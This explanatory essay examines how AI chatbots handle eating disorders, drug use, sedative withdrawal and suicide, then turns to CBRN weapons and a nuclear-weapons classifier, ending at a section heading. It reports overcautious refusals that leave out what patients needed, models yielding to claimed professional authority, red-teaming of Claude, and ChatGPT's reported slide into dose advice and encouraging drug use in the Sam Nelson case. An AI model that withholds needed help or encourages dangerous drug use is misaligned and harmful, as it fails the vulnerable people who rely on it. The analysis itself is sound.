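The replies to the patient were far better than a bare refusal. All five listed warning signs that might call for emergency care and named people or places to ask for a bridging prescription, such as the retired psychiatrist's office, the new psychiatrist, a pharmacist or an emergency department. The replies to the psychiatrist also suggested a drug to prevent seizures, but all five warned that a ten-day reduction was unsafe or lacked good evidence. The main evaluation scored the replies to the patient 2.0 out of 4 for omission harm and the replies to the psychiatrist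 0.2.

How much the patient lost is debatable. A psychiatrist can examine the patient, prescribe the anti-seizure drug and change the plan if something goes wrong. The patient can do none of this, and the tablets run out on the last day of the schedule. The patient most needs someone who will prescribe more within ten days, and Claude Opus's answers dealt with that fairly well. They offered much less to a patient whom every clinic turns away, and whose only alternative to a chatbot's plan is no plan at all.

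The benchmark's two AI judges completely disagreed about the case. Gemini 3 Flash gave all ten answers a zero for omission harm, whether or not they contained a schedule. Its rubric caps the score at 1 if a reply offers a concrete way forward, such as going to an emergency department. Two physicians who applied the same rubric to one of Claude Opus's refusals also gave it a zero. The other judge, Claude Opus, carried out the main evaluation, which checked each answer, including its own, against a list of actions the answer should contain.

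The choice of judge also changes the wider result. IatroBench has 22 pairs of scenarios in which a patient and a doctor ask about the same problem. When Claude Opus graded its own answers, its omission score was 0.65 higher for patients than for doctors, but the difference was only 0.06 when Gemini graded them. Across five models, the average difference was 0.38 in the main evaluation. It was 0.22 with Gemini as the judge, mostly because of Meta's Llama 4. Gringras left the sixth model, GPT-5.2, out of the average because it often returned blank answers to doctors.

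The checklist gives better evidence that models withhold more from patients than from doctors. Gringras had marked in advance which actions, such as giving a schedule for a sedative, were likely to conflict with safety training. The models completed 69% of these for patients and 82% for doctors. For other actions, such as warning against stopping suddenly, the figures were 71% and 73%. A judge who graded the patients' answers more harshly would have marked down both kinds of action. But the comparison covers only eight pairs of scenarios, and nobody checked Claude Opus's grading of the individual actions.

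Some models, though, could discuss drug use without leaving out much that mattered. IatroBench also has nine harm-reduction scenarios about people who can't or won't use formal care. By its own grading, Claude Opus averaged no more than 1 out of 4 for omission harm on any of them, while Llama 4 averaged at least 2 on all nine. Gringras ran these tests in February 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

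Giving fuller answers to anyone who claims to be a doctor would be risky because a chatbot can't check the claim. Pucci and colleagues found that one of their models gave in far more often when the user claimed professional authority. The rule would also leave out patients without a doctor, who have the fewest other sources of help.

A recent lawsuit concerns the opposite risk. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese national with epilepsy sued OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that the schedule contributed to her death. Her situation differs from that of the patient in IatroBench, who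 will soon be forced to stop suddenly and wants to avoid it. But a chatbot that gives schedules to anyone who asks would have to tell these cases apart, and a user may not give it enough information to do so.

### Are the answers accurate?

A chatbot that answers more drug questions helps only if its answers are right. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, all now old, on 2,160 questions about drug use. About three quarters were yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a particular drug. The rest were about quantities, such as a dose or how long an effect lasts, or about the risk of combining two drugs. The reference answers came from harm-reduction sources.

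No model reached 90% on the yes-or-no questions when relying only on what it had learned in training. Most scored between 82% and 89%, and their mistakes tended towards caution. When GPT-4.1 answered yes, it was right 96% of the time, but it answered yes to only 78% of the questions where yes was correct. One medical model answered no to most questions and scored 59%.

Quantities were a much bigger problem, with accuracy often below 60% even when the researchers allowed for some error. Some of their criticism is too strict. In one example, they present the model's figure as a dangerous mistake because it is higher than the source's, but the source gives only a minimum, so the two don't conflict. Still, a model that gets so many figures wrong shouldn't tell people how much of a drug to take.

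The models usually overstated the danger of combining drugs, but a few of their mistakes seriously understated it. OpenAI's o4-mini described opioids with ketamine as low risk under careful medical supervision. The reference answer was "Dangerous", because a person who passes out can choke on vomit. The model's answer is also useless to someone asking a chatbot at a party, who has no medical supervision.

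Wang, Diao and colleagues then gave the models relevant passages from the harm-reduction sources along with each question. Most scores on the yes-or-no questions rose, with the highest reaching 95%. The models no longer made the most severe underestimates of the risks of combining drugs, but they made milder ones more often. A developer could therefore have a chatbot explain known dangers from a checked source but refuse to work out anyone's dose, which wouldn't be possible if the chatbot treated every drug question alike.

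Helpline referrals can be inaccurate too. Brenda Curtis of America's National Institutes of Health helped to run a 2024 study of AI answers to questions from online recovery forums. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Curtis said that clinicians often found the answers warm and of high quality, but that some gave incorrect helplines and others endorsed detoxing at home when it required medical supervision. A warm tone makes such mistakes more dangerous, because people are more likely to trust the answer.

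### The death of Sam Nelson

In November 2023 Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old in California, asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. Kratom is a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects. He said he wanted to avoid an overdose and could find little information online. ChatGPT refused within four seconds and told him to see a health professional, according to a report by the news site SFGate that the AI Incident Database reproduces. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

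That refusal did not address the worry he had just expressed. ChatGPT could have told him, without naming an amount, not to mix kratom with alcohol or sedatives, how to recognise an overdose and when to call an ambulance. Nobody can know whether this would have changed what followed.

Over the next 18 months, Nelson used ChatGPT for homework and computer problems, talked to it about anxiety and depression, and asked it about the drugs he was taking, often several at once. His mother later gave the chat logs to SFGate. According to Filter's summary of the SFGate report, ChatGPT went from refusing to advising him on doses, and then to encouraging him. It once wrote "Hell yes, let's go full trippy mode" and recommended more cough syrup next time so that he would hallucinate more vividly.

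In May 2025 Nelson told his mother about his drug use and went to a clinic, where they agreed on a treatment plan. The next day she found him dead in his bedroom at age 19. He had taken alcohol, kratom and Xanax (alprazolam), a combination he had discussed with ChatGPT hours earlier.

His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. They say he would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming (CBS News, *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*). According to the complaint, ChatGPT became more specific about drugs after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 (Dataconomy, *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son’s overdose*, 2026). His mother has testified in Congress that ChatGPT assured him the combination was safe (Mathrubhumi, 2026). The parents want the court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting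 ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

OpenAI expressed condolences and said it was strengthening its safeguards, according to AI Incident Database's *Sam Nelson*. Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from Nelson's family and their lawyers, and the published extracts are a small part of 18 months of messages. The extracts can't show how he would have behaved without the chatbot. But if they are accurate, the replies were indefensible whatever the court decides about the cause of death.

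The case is a strong argument against simply making chatbots more willing to talk about drugs, but a weaker one against harm reduction, because advice on how to hallucinate more vividly increases the danger. A firm rule against recommending doses would have prevented the worst of the published replies while still allowing ChatGPT to warn him that combining alcohol, alprazolam and kratom can stop a person's breathing.

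A safeguard that checked each message separately would also have missed that, over months, the same user was taking more drugs, combining them, and describing anxiety and depression. That pattern was a reason to bring up treatment long before he brought it up with his mother.

### What to offer in place of the crisis response

These studies graded what chatbots wrote and did not track what happened to real users. The case for any alternative to refusing and giving a helpline therefore rests on what clinicians know about each condition and on the failures above. Replies about eating disorders and replies about drug use need to differ in both what they include and what they leave out.

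| Situation | What the reply needs | What to leave out | Where to refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about food or exercise, no sign of illness | An ordinary, balanced answer | Praise for eating less, targets nobody asked for | Usually nowhere |
| The same question with signs of an eating disorder | A question about what lies behind it, support for regular meals, the medical dangers | Figures, weight goals, praise for self-control | A doctor or eating disorder service |
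| Someone is going to take a drug | Dangerous combinations, lost tolerance, signs of overdose, advice not to use alone | Personal doses, ways to strengthen the effect, encouragement | A harm-reduction or drug service |
| Someone is running out of a medicine that is dangerous to stop | A warning about stopping suddenly, signs of withdrawal, ways to get a temporary prescription | A home-made schedule presented as safe | A prescriber before the supply ends, otherwise emergency care |
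| Possible overdose or severe withdrawal | An instruction to call an ambulance, then what to do while waiting | Anything that delays the call | Emergency services |

Of these situations, an overdose is the closest to the one developers designed the crisis response for, but the person needs an ambulance rather than a counselling line. Someone in any of these situations may also be suicidal, and the reply should then include help for that too.

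Asking the user is the easiest way to find out whether a request about food comes from someone with an eating disorder. Wang, Chu and colleagues got safer answers from models when the illness was disclosed. Asking won't always reveal it, because some people hide an eating disorder and others don't recognise it. It therefore makes sense to leave numerical targets and talk of good and bad foods out of the usual answer. An athlete who wants figures can ask for them in a follow-up message.

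In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose a gentler refusal in which the chatbot acknowledges the person's feelings, explains plainly that it has limits, offers a few safe options and helps plan the next step. They present this as an idea to test and have no data on whether it works. This approach would probably suit a lonely person better than an abrupt script, but it suits an overdose badly because several rounds of sympathetic conversation take time. With an eating disorder, the chatbot would have to be careful to sympathise with the fear and not with the plan to eat less. A kinder refusal still doesn't supply the missing fact, so it would have done little to answer Nelson's first question unless one of the options was information about overdoses.

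Some drug services have built narrower tools. Drugbot, a chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, gives harm-reduction information but avoids questions about buying or making drugs. It does not give its own guidance on detoxing or recommend medicines, and it directs people to human help if they mention signs of overdose risk, wounds or injecting for the first time. Its makers developed it with harm-reduction workers and revised it after user feedback. Filter's article about Drugbot relies largely on Cranstoun and includes no evidence on whether the chatbot prevents overdoses. A general chatbot could apply the same limits only to drug questions.

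Running out of a sedative remains the hardest case. A chatbot can explain why doctors reduce the dose slowly and help write an urgent message to a clinic without producing a personal schedule. But the patient may reply that the clinic, the pharmacist and the emergency department have all refused to help. Gringras assumes in his scoring that information is better than silence when patients can't get help through the usual routes, but he accepts that readers who worry more about unsupervised treatment may give his omission scores less weight. A developer has to choose between these views before the patient asks, even if the chatbot also gives a helpline number.

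## When is one shared response the better choice?

A shared response is better when the same process keeps several problems going, or when people need the same help whatever their problem is. Medicine and emergency management have examples of both. Professionals in those fields also pick out the most urgent cases first or add specific instructions afterwards, unlike a chatbot that gives everyone the same crisis response.

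One argument for a shared treatment in psychiatry is that many patients have more than one disorder. A therapist who uses a separate manual for each disorder has to learn them all and then decide which to use first. Cai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, call cognitive behavioural therapy for single disorders a gold standard, but say it can be inefficient when patients have several disorders and services are stretched.

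A shared treatment could be slightly less effective for each patient and still help more people overall. Suppose a specialised therapy helps 60% of the people who get it, but there are only enough trained therapists for a quarter of patients. It helps 15% of all patients. A shared therapy that helps 55% of the people who get it and reaches half of all patients helps 27.5%. Similarly, a developer with a small safety team could do more good by writing one careful shared reply than five poor ones.

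### Treating several disorders in the same way

The Unified Protocol is the most widely studied shared therapy for anxiety, depression and related disorders. The psychologist David Barlow and colleagues at Boston University developed it on the theory that people with these disorders have intense negative emotions, judge them harshly and try to avoid them. Avoidance brings relief, so people keep doing it and never learn that they can bear the feeling. Patients practise noticing their emotions, questioning their first interpretation, tolerating sensations such as a racing heart, and finally facing what they fear. Someone who fears panic attacks and someone who fears parties avoid different things, but both can learn to tolerate the fear.

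A trial published in 2017 enrolled 223 adults whose main problem was panic disorder, generalised anxiety disorder, OCD or social anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned 88 of them to the Unified Protocol, 91 to the established therapy for their own disorder and 44 to a waiting list. Interviewers who didn't know which group a person was in rated the severity of the main disorder from 0 to 8. The average fell from about 5.5 to about 3 with either therapy, but only to 4.6 on the waiting list. After treatment, 64% of the Unified Protocol group no longer met the criteria for their main disorder, compared with 57% of the group given disorder-specific therapy and 27% of the waiting-list group.

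The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.75 points would not matter clinically. In their main estimate, the specific therapies were ahead by 0.25 points, with a plausible range from 0.26 behind to 0.75 ahead, so the result only just met their standard for equivalence. Completion rates differed more clearly, with about 88% of patients completing the Unified Protocol and 69% completing the specific therapies. This may be because the Unified Protocol starts with work on motivation.

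The number and length of sessions in this trial still depended on diagnosis. In both therapies, people with panic disorder got 12 sessions and everyone else got 16, and people with OCD had longer sessions. Only 35 people in the two therapy groups had OCD as their main problem, too few to show whether the Unified Protocol works as well for them as therapy designed for OCD.

The wider evidence supports this. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of transdiagnostic cognitive behavioural therapies* (Schaeuffele, Meine and colleagues, 2024) pooled 53 trials, including this one, with 6,705 participants. Eight trials compared a shared therapy directly with therapy for a single disorder, and the average difference was close to zero. No trial was free of possible bias. Schaeuffele and colleagues say their results can't show how well the shared therapies work for each diagnosis, and they don't know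 whether some patients should avoid them.

Enhanced cognitive behavioural therapy applies the same idea to eating disorders. Its developers argue that largely the same beliefs and habits maintain all eating disorders, especially judging oneself by weight and shape and dieting rigidly. *Transdiagnostic cognitive-behavioral therapy for patients with eating disorders* (2009) reports a trial with 154 outpatients, none of them markedly underweight. Sixty weeks after treatment, 51% had symptoms close to the normal range, and the outcome did not depend on which eating disorder a patient had.

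That trial compared a simple version of the therapy with a broader one that also addressed problems such as perfectionism and low self-esteem. The two versions worked equally well on average. But patients with marked problems of that kind seemed to do better with the broader version, and other patients with the simpler one. If that is right, a patient's other difficulties were a better guide to treatment than the specific eating disorder diagnosis.

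Fairburn, Bailey-Straebler and colleagues (2015), in *A transdiagnostic comparison of enhanced cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT-E) and interpersonal psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 130 patients to CBT-E or to interpersonal psychotherapy, which works on relationships. After 20 weeks, 65.5% of the CBT-E group and 33.3% of the other group were in remission. Sixty weeks later, the figures were 69.4% and 49.0%. These percentages leave out patients who missed the assessment, and counting them all as still ill would lower the later figures to 52% and 37%.

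Both therapies in that trial were shared, so it shows that a shared therapy can work well, but not that it works as well as separate ones. For bulimia, *Accessibility of Psychological Treatments for Bulimia Nervosa* reports no evidence that the enhanced therapy is more effective than the older therapy designed for bulimia alone. A shared therapy only has to match the specific one to be worth having, but a lack of evidence for a difference doesn't prove that they match.

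The case for one shared response is weaker for anorexia. In *Enhanced cognitive behaviour therapy for adults with anorexia nervosa*, Fairburn, Cooper and colleagues (2013) offered 99 adults 40 sessions instead of the usual 20, and 64% completed them. According to *Treatment escalation for people with anorexia nervosa*, it is unclear whether the therapy is better than comparable ones.

None of these trials supports giving the same reply to people who are suicidal, starving or taking drugs. The 2017 trial excluded anyone at high risk of suicide or with a recent substance use disorder, because those problems needed treatment first or at the same time. *Remotely Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adults With an Eating Disorder* notes that trials of the enhanced therapy often exclude such patients too. A few of the trials that Schaeuffele and colleagues pooled admitted people with drug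 or alcohol problems, but the analysis covered only changes in anxiety and depression. The best medical evidence for shared treatment therefore comes mostly from patients whom clinicians had already sorted, while a single crisis response combines conditions that those clinicians had separated.

Shared responses may eventually cover more harms. *Implementation of two transdiagnostic interventions based on emotional regulation*, a paper on alcohol treatment in Spain, cites a meta-analysis in which teaching people to manage their emotions led to a moderate reduction in substance use. Dialectical behaviour therapy already treats both suicidal behaviour and non-suicidal self-injury. Even within that therapy, Saltz and Leibowicz explain, therapists teach people who self-injure other ways to relieve distress, and may add more intensive safety planning for people with suicidal thoughts. A shared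 therapy can reduce the cause of several problems over several months, but that doesn't determine what a chatbot should tell somebody who is in alcohol withdrawal tonight.

### One siren, different instructions

Emergency planners use the same organisation for different disasters more than they use the same response measures. *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* (1991), from the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, criticises classifying disasters by their physical cause, such as hurricanes, earthquakes or chemical explosions. It also questions the usual distinction between natural and technological disasters, and favours thinking about disasters in general terms.

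A shared response is practical when different hazards require the same tasks. Whether a river floods or a tanker leaks, somebody has to decide whether to evacuate, give a warning that people believe, keep the police and hospitals in contact, and find beds for evacuees. A town with a separate warning system for each hazard would practise each one less often, and its staff might lose time deciding which to use.

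This approach became known as all-hazards planning, and it combines shared plans with hazard-specific ones. The planning guide that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency gives to states and towns describes a common format with a basic plan, annexes for functions such as warning and communications, and further annexes for particular hazards. A town can use the same siren for a tornado and a flood, but it needs different instructions for each, because going down to the cellar is good advice in a tornado and can drown people in a flood.

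Sharing also has a limit when the emergency is extreme. *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay on the Social Science Research Council's website, treats Hurricane Katrina as a textbook catastrophe rather than an ordinary disaster. The storm disabled much of the local emergency system. When responses to different harms share a function, one failure can affect them all, as testers of ChatGPT's parent alerts found when no alert arrived for suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. A chatbot developer can reasonably build one alert system for all three, but then has to test it for each group of people who depend on it.

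### Starting with suicide

Two recent efforts to set standards for chatbots chose a narrow subject. In March 2026, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, brought together more than 50 people to discuss suicide and non-suicidal self-injury. Saltz and Leibowicz, who wrote the workshop's primer, argue that starting with these dangers makes agreement easier because almost everyone accepts that chatbots must handle them better. The companies still had no common answer to basic questions, such as how to recognise suicidal thoughts or when to involve a human. Adding eating disorders, psychosis and drug use would have multiplied the disagreements before the first few were settled.

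The mental health company Spring Health has an even narrower test, VERA-MH, which covers only suicidal thoughts. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) argue that focusing on a single high-risk problem allows more clinical detail, clearer expectations and criteria that developers can act on. They present the test as a foundation for adding other areas of mental health later.

In VERA-MH, an AI model plays 100 invented users, 90 at some risk of suicide and 10 at none. Another model grades each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about specific faults, so developers can see what the chatbot did wrong. Clinicians who graded the same conversations agreed with each other at a level of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the AI judge agreed with the clinicians at least as well as they agreed with each other.

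Agreement among VERA-MH's clinicians looks much better than agreement among the doctors in SIM-VAIL, which tests five vulnerabilities. However, the two studies measured agreement differently, and VERA-MH's clinicians had practised together first. Belli and colleagues credit the step-by-step questions for much of the consistency. Still, precise questions are far easier to write about one danger than about mental health as a whole, so the comparison gives some support to starting with one danger.

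The objection is that people with other conditions have to wait. If VERA-MH's judge finds no suicide risk in a conversation, it marks every part of the test as not relevant and stops. A chatbot could give a severe diet to a starving user who isn't suicidal without affecting its score. Belli and colleagues say that VERA-MH is not a universal mental health benchmark. Its full name, though, is Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, and a company could easily advertise a good result as covering all of mental health.

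Suicide is a sensible place to start, because someone can die within hours of a bad answer and the public pressure to act is strong. That doesn't justify leaving the order of the other harms to chance. In the Northeastern tests, safeguards held for suicide and failed for eating disorders and substance use, as one would expect if developers worked on suicide first and never reached the others. The slow part of building an evaluation is the clinical work of writing the questions and invented users. Computing is a small expense by comparison, since Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that one evaluation costs about $220. A version for eating disorders could reuse the software and the format.

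Both projects are arguments for narrow categories in testing, and they offer little support for giving everyone in a broad category the reply designed for suicide.

### Which parts of a reply can be shared?

VERA-MH grades whether a chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, sounds supportive and is honest about the limits of AI. These criteria would also make sense for an eating disorder or a drug problem. SIM-VAIL found that chatbots' faults tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that improving such general skills could help many kinds of user at once. But what the chatbot should say differs much more from one problem to another.

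| Part of the reply | What can be the same | What has to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Reading the whole conversation instead of single messages | The signs, such as despair in one person and pride in eating less in another |
| Warmth | Taking the person seriously and not blaming them | Which beliefs and plans to avoid endorsing |
| Immediate danger | Asking about suicide and about physical symptoms | Which symptoms need an ambulance |
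| Reaching a human | Offering to help with the call or message | Which human |
| Information | When to call emergency services | Nearly everything else, including figures, doses and interactions |
| Discouragement | Advising against anything that could kill the person soon | Whether "stop" is safe advice |
| Referral | Checking that the service exists and is open | The service itself |

Even the parts of a response that can be shared across different harms need some adjustment, though warmth is the easiest to share. A chatbot that looks only for distress will miss someone who is starving but seems cheerful, and one that asks only about suicide will miss the risk of an accidental overdose.

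Suicide prevention programmes already train ordinary people to provide mainly the shared part of the response. In QPR (question, persuade, refer), a teacher or neighbour learns to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Before the Partnership on AI workshop, one participant asked whether chatbots might play this role. It suits them fairly well because it doesn't involve providing therapy. But a suicide line isn't the right place to send every troubled person, so a chatbot would need a wider range of referrals.

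Connecting users to a human is probably the shared function with the most room for improvement. In a warm handoff, a professional connects the patient directly with the next person who will help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that this worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with anxiety and depression, although the study they cite is correlational and comes from a single children's clinic. In early 2026, they knew of no company whose chatbot connected people at risk of suicide or self-harm directly to human support. A developer could build one such connection for all conditions if the person at the other end knew how to direct each caller.

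Chatbots also tend to close conversations they should keep open. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a study of six models in which mental health professionals looked for five behaviours: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a resource and inviting them to keep talking. Few of the models consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation going. In another study, an open model became less likely to invite further talk as the signs of suicide risk increased. Ending the conversation leaves a suicidal person alone and removes the chance to find out whether suicide is the problem at all.

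### When the problem is unclear, or there are several

A shared response is most useful when nobody yet knows what is wrong. Suppose someone writes that they are shaking, haven't slept and can't go on like this. They might be suicidal, withdrawing from alcohol or badly undernourished, so a reply written for any one of these would be a guess. The chatbot could instead say it is glad they wrote, then ask whether they are thinking of suicide and whether they have taken anything, stopped taking anything or fainted. It should also tell them to call an ambulance at once if they are confused, have a seizure or struggle to breathe.

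An emergency phone number works similarly. The caller doesn't have to know whether they need the police, the fire service or an ambulance, because the operator asks a few questions and decides. But the call helps only because the operator then sends a particular service. A chatbot that responds to ten messages in a row with general concern has extended the shared opening into a longer crisis response instead of moving on to specific help.

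Until the person answers, the chatbot can follow the strictest limits that apply to any of the likely conditions. It can leave out self-harm methods and figures for weight or food, and avoid telling them to stop a drug suddenly. The person loses little if they haven't asked for any of those things.

A shared response works less well when the right answer depends on the person's intent. Someone who asks whether two drugs are dangerous together may want to stay alive, and a clear warning could save them. If they are suicidal, they learn about a method from the same warning. The chatbot can still say that the combination is dangerous, give no amounts, ask directly about suicide and explain what to do if they have already taken the drugs together. That is a reasonable compromise, but no shared wording removes the risk completely.

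When someone has several problems, a chatbot can deal first with the one that could kill soonest. For example, it would respond to an overdose before talking about drinking less, and to a suicide plan for tonight before offering a referral for bulimia. The researchers in the 2017 trial followed a similar rule when they excluded people whose other problems needed attention first.

For less urgent combinations, the shared approach may have an advantage. In the 2017 trial, 84% of participants had more than one disorder. In an exploratory comparison after treatment, 39 of 63 people in the Unified Protocol group had no remaining emotional disorder, compared with 27 of 57 in the group given specific therapies. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the gap, but it is also what one would expect from a therapy that works on a common cause.

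Dealing with problems in order of urgency doesn't help when the right advice for one makes another worse. A person who depends on a sedative and is about to run out needs a new prescription to avoid stopping suddenly. If that person is also suicidal, having a month's supply of tablets in the house is dangerous. Doctors can prescribe a few days' worth at a time. A chatbot can't do that, but it can urge the person to tell the prescriber about both the dependence and the suicidal thoughts. A script written for either problem alone would probably leave out that advice.

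## Do chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons belong in one category?

One category is enough for a rule that a chatbot must not help anyone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it works much less well for measuring how dangerous a model has become. A chatbot supplies knowledge, not materials, and a lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle to building some of these weapons than others.

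Governments and AI companies call the group CBRN, after the four initials. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the weapons thresholds in their own safety policies, but still name all four types in the documents they write for regulators.

### From "mass destruction" to CBRN

The grouping is almost as old as the atomic bomb. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011) traces official talk of mass destruction back at least to a joint communiqué by the American president and the British prime minister in November 1945. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic weapons, radioactive weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable effects.

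The term CBRN groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by what causes the harm, regardless of how much harm there is, so a gas attack that kills nobody still counts. That suits soldiers and emergency crews, who have to recognise contamination and protect themselves from it however many victims there are.

"Mass destruction" has been harder to define. Seth Carus, an American defence scholar, collected dozens of definitions and recommended returning to the UN's. American criminal law extends the term to ordinary bombs, so prosecutors could charge one of the Boston Marathon bombers with using a weapon of mass destruction.

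Other critics object to the category itself. In *Dismantling the Concept Of 'Weapons of Mass Destruction'*, the physicist Panofsky (1998) compared nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on how many people they can kill, how well people can protect themselves, who might use them and what the law allows. He judged chemical weapons so much less lethal for their weight than nuclear ones that calling them weapons of mass destruction was misleading, and suggested "weapons of terror" instead. Masks, protective clothing and sometimes vaccines give some protection against chemical and biological attacks, but almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear warhead.

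The order is different for terrorism. Panofsky thought terrorists were unlikely to build a nuclear weapon without a state's support, but considered chemical and biological terrorism a clear danger because the science was widely known and most of the ingredients had civilian uses. Governments can therefore prevent nuclear terrorism mainly by guarding weapons and material, while preventing chemical and biological terrorism depends more on intelligence and police work.

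Panofsky also worried about hints from the United States that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Such a threat may deter an attacker, but it gives nuclear weapons an extra purpose and makes it harder to persuade other countries to do without them. A shared label makes the threat sound more proportionate than it is by presenting a gas attack and a nuclear strike as the same kind of event.

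In *The End of “WMD”*, Cirincione (2005) explained that a Carnegie Endowment book on these weapons had stopped using the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" because it "confuses officials, befuddles the public" and justifies policies that a more accurate assessment would not support. Two years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq over stockpiles of such weapons that turned out not to exist. Enemark also wants to abandon the term, and is most concerned about analogies between nuclear and biological weapons, which can lead governments to choose the wrong countermeasures. For example, inspectors can't control germs by counting and sealing them, as they do with nuclear material, because germs occur in nature and multiply.

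The arguments for keeping the category are mostly diplomatic and organisational. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of 'WMD'* points out that the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty both restrict weapons of mass destruction without defining them, so abandoning the term would lead to disputes over what they prohibit. The article counts the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms control efforts ever, and suggests that swarms of armed drones may deserve similar treatment. A broad category can cover a new weapon without a new treaty, but it can also become so broad that it means very little.

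Grouping helps negotiators too. Countries in the Middle East disagree about whose weapons are the problem, and a proposal to ban all these weapons from the region gives each side something to ask for. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, so the Council did not have to negotiate three separate resolutions. Grouping also helps emergency services, because one trained team can cordon off a site, test for contamination and clean people up in several kinds of attack.

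These are good reasons to share laws, negotiations and emergency crews, but they have little to do with whether a developer can use one test to detect that its model has become dangerous.

### What differs when the help comes from a chatbot

AI developers care most about uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives someone beyond what their existing tools provide. How much uplift a chatbot can give depends on what was stopping the person before.

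| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main barrier** | Skill and controlled ingredients, many of which have civilian uses | Mostly skill and practical experience | Mostly access to material, which governments license and guard | Material and equipment, as well as classified expertise |
| **Can the harm spread by itself?** | No | Yes, if the disease is contagious | No, though contamination can last | No, though fallout can travel far |
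| **Legitimate users with similar questions** | Very many, in industry, farming and education | Very many, in medicine, research and education | Fewer, mainly in hospitals, industry and radiation safety | Fewer specialists, but many students and people following the news |
| **Main international controls** | A ban with inspections | A ban without routine inspections | No dedicated ban; rules on radioactive sources | A treaty against their spread, with inspections; five states may keep them |

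Biological weapons stand out on two of these rows. Knowledge is a large part of the barrier, and it is the part a chatbot can lower. A contagious disease can also harm far more people than the attacker reaches directly. International safeguards against these weapons are weak too. The treaty banning them had no means of verification when Panofsky wrote in 1998, and negotiations to add some collapsed in 2001, so there is no inspectorate to catch the consequences if a chatbot gives away something it shouldn't.

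A nuclear weapon could do at least as much damage, but a chatbot can't supply the material, and it can't have learned secrets that were never in its training data. Secrecy may weaken as a protection in a way that the need for material doesn't, because a capable enough model could work out some things it has never read. In April 2025 OpenAI already described itself as "on the cusp of systems that can do new science".

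The third row affects how strict a filter can be. All four subjects are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can protect or harm, but they differ in how many people a mistaken block would affect. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of chemistry questions hinders schoolchildren, farmers and pharmacists every day. The same error rate on radiation questions would inconvenience far fewer people. The reasoning behind intervention thresholds therefore implies that a developer should require stronger evidence to block a chemistry question than to block a radiation question, if the danger is otherwise equal.

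### A detector for one weapon

Anthropic has built a classifier for nuclear weapons alone, working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Axios reported the result in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* in August 2025, and described the underlying difficulty as telling a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

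The agency's staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list so that it could be shared outside classified settings. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it tested on hundreds of invented prompts because the agency couldn't share secrets and the company couldn't share users' conversations.

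The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. For all three figures to be correct, nearly three quarters of the test prompts must have been dangerous. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4% even though the classifier raised no false alarms on those 80.

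Even a low false-alarm rate would matter in real traffic. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic saw false alarms after it began monitoring a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, showed that they were harmless.

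The classifier also flagged test messages from Anthropic's staff, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the staff were sending deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful attacker would avoid.

The project is a good argument for separate detectors. Almost everything that made it hard was specific to nuclear weapons, including the secrecy, the choice of partner and the difficulty of telling dangerous questions from discussion of world news. A detector for dangerous questions about disease would need different warning signs and would have to avoid flagging a different group of innocent people. The same team can still review what separate detectors flag, and the extra context helped at that stage.

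### How the companies have redrawn the group

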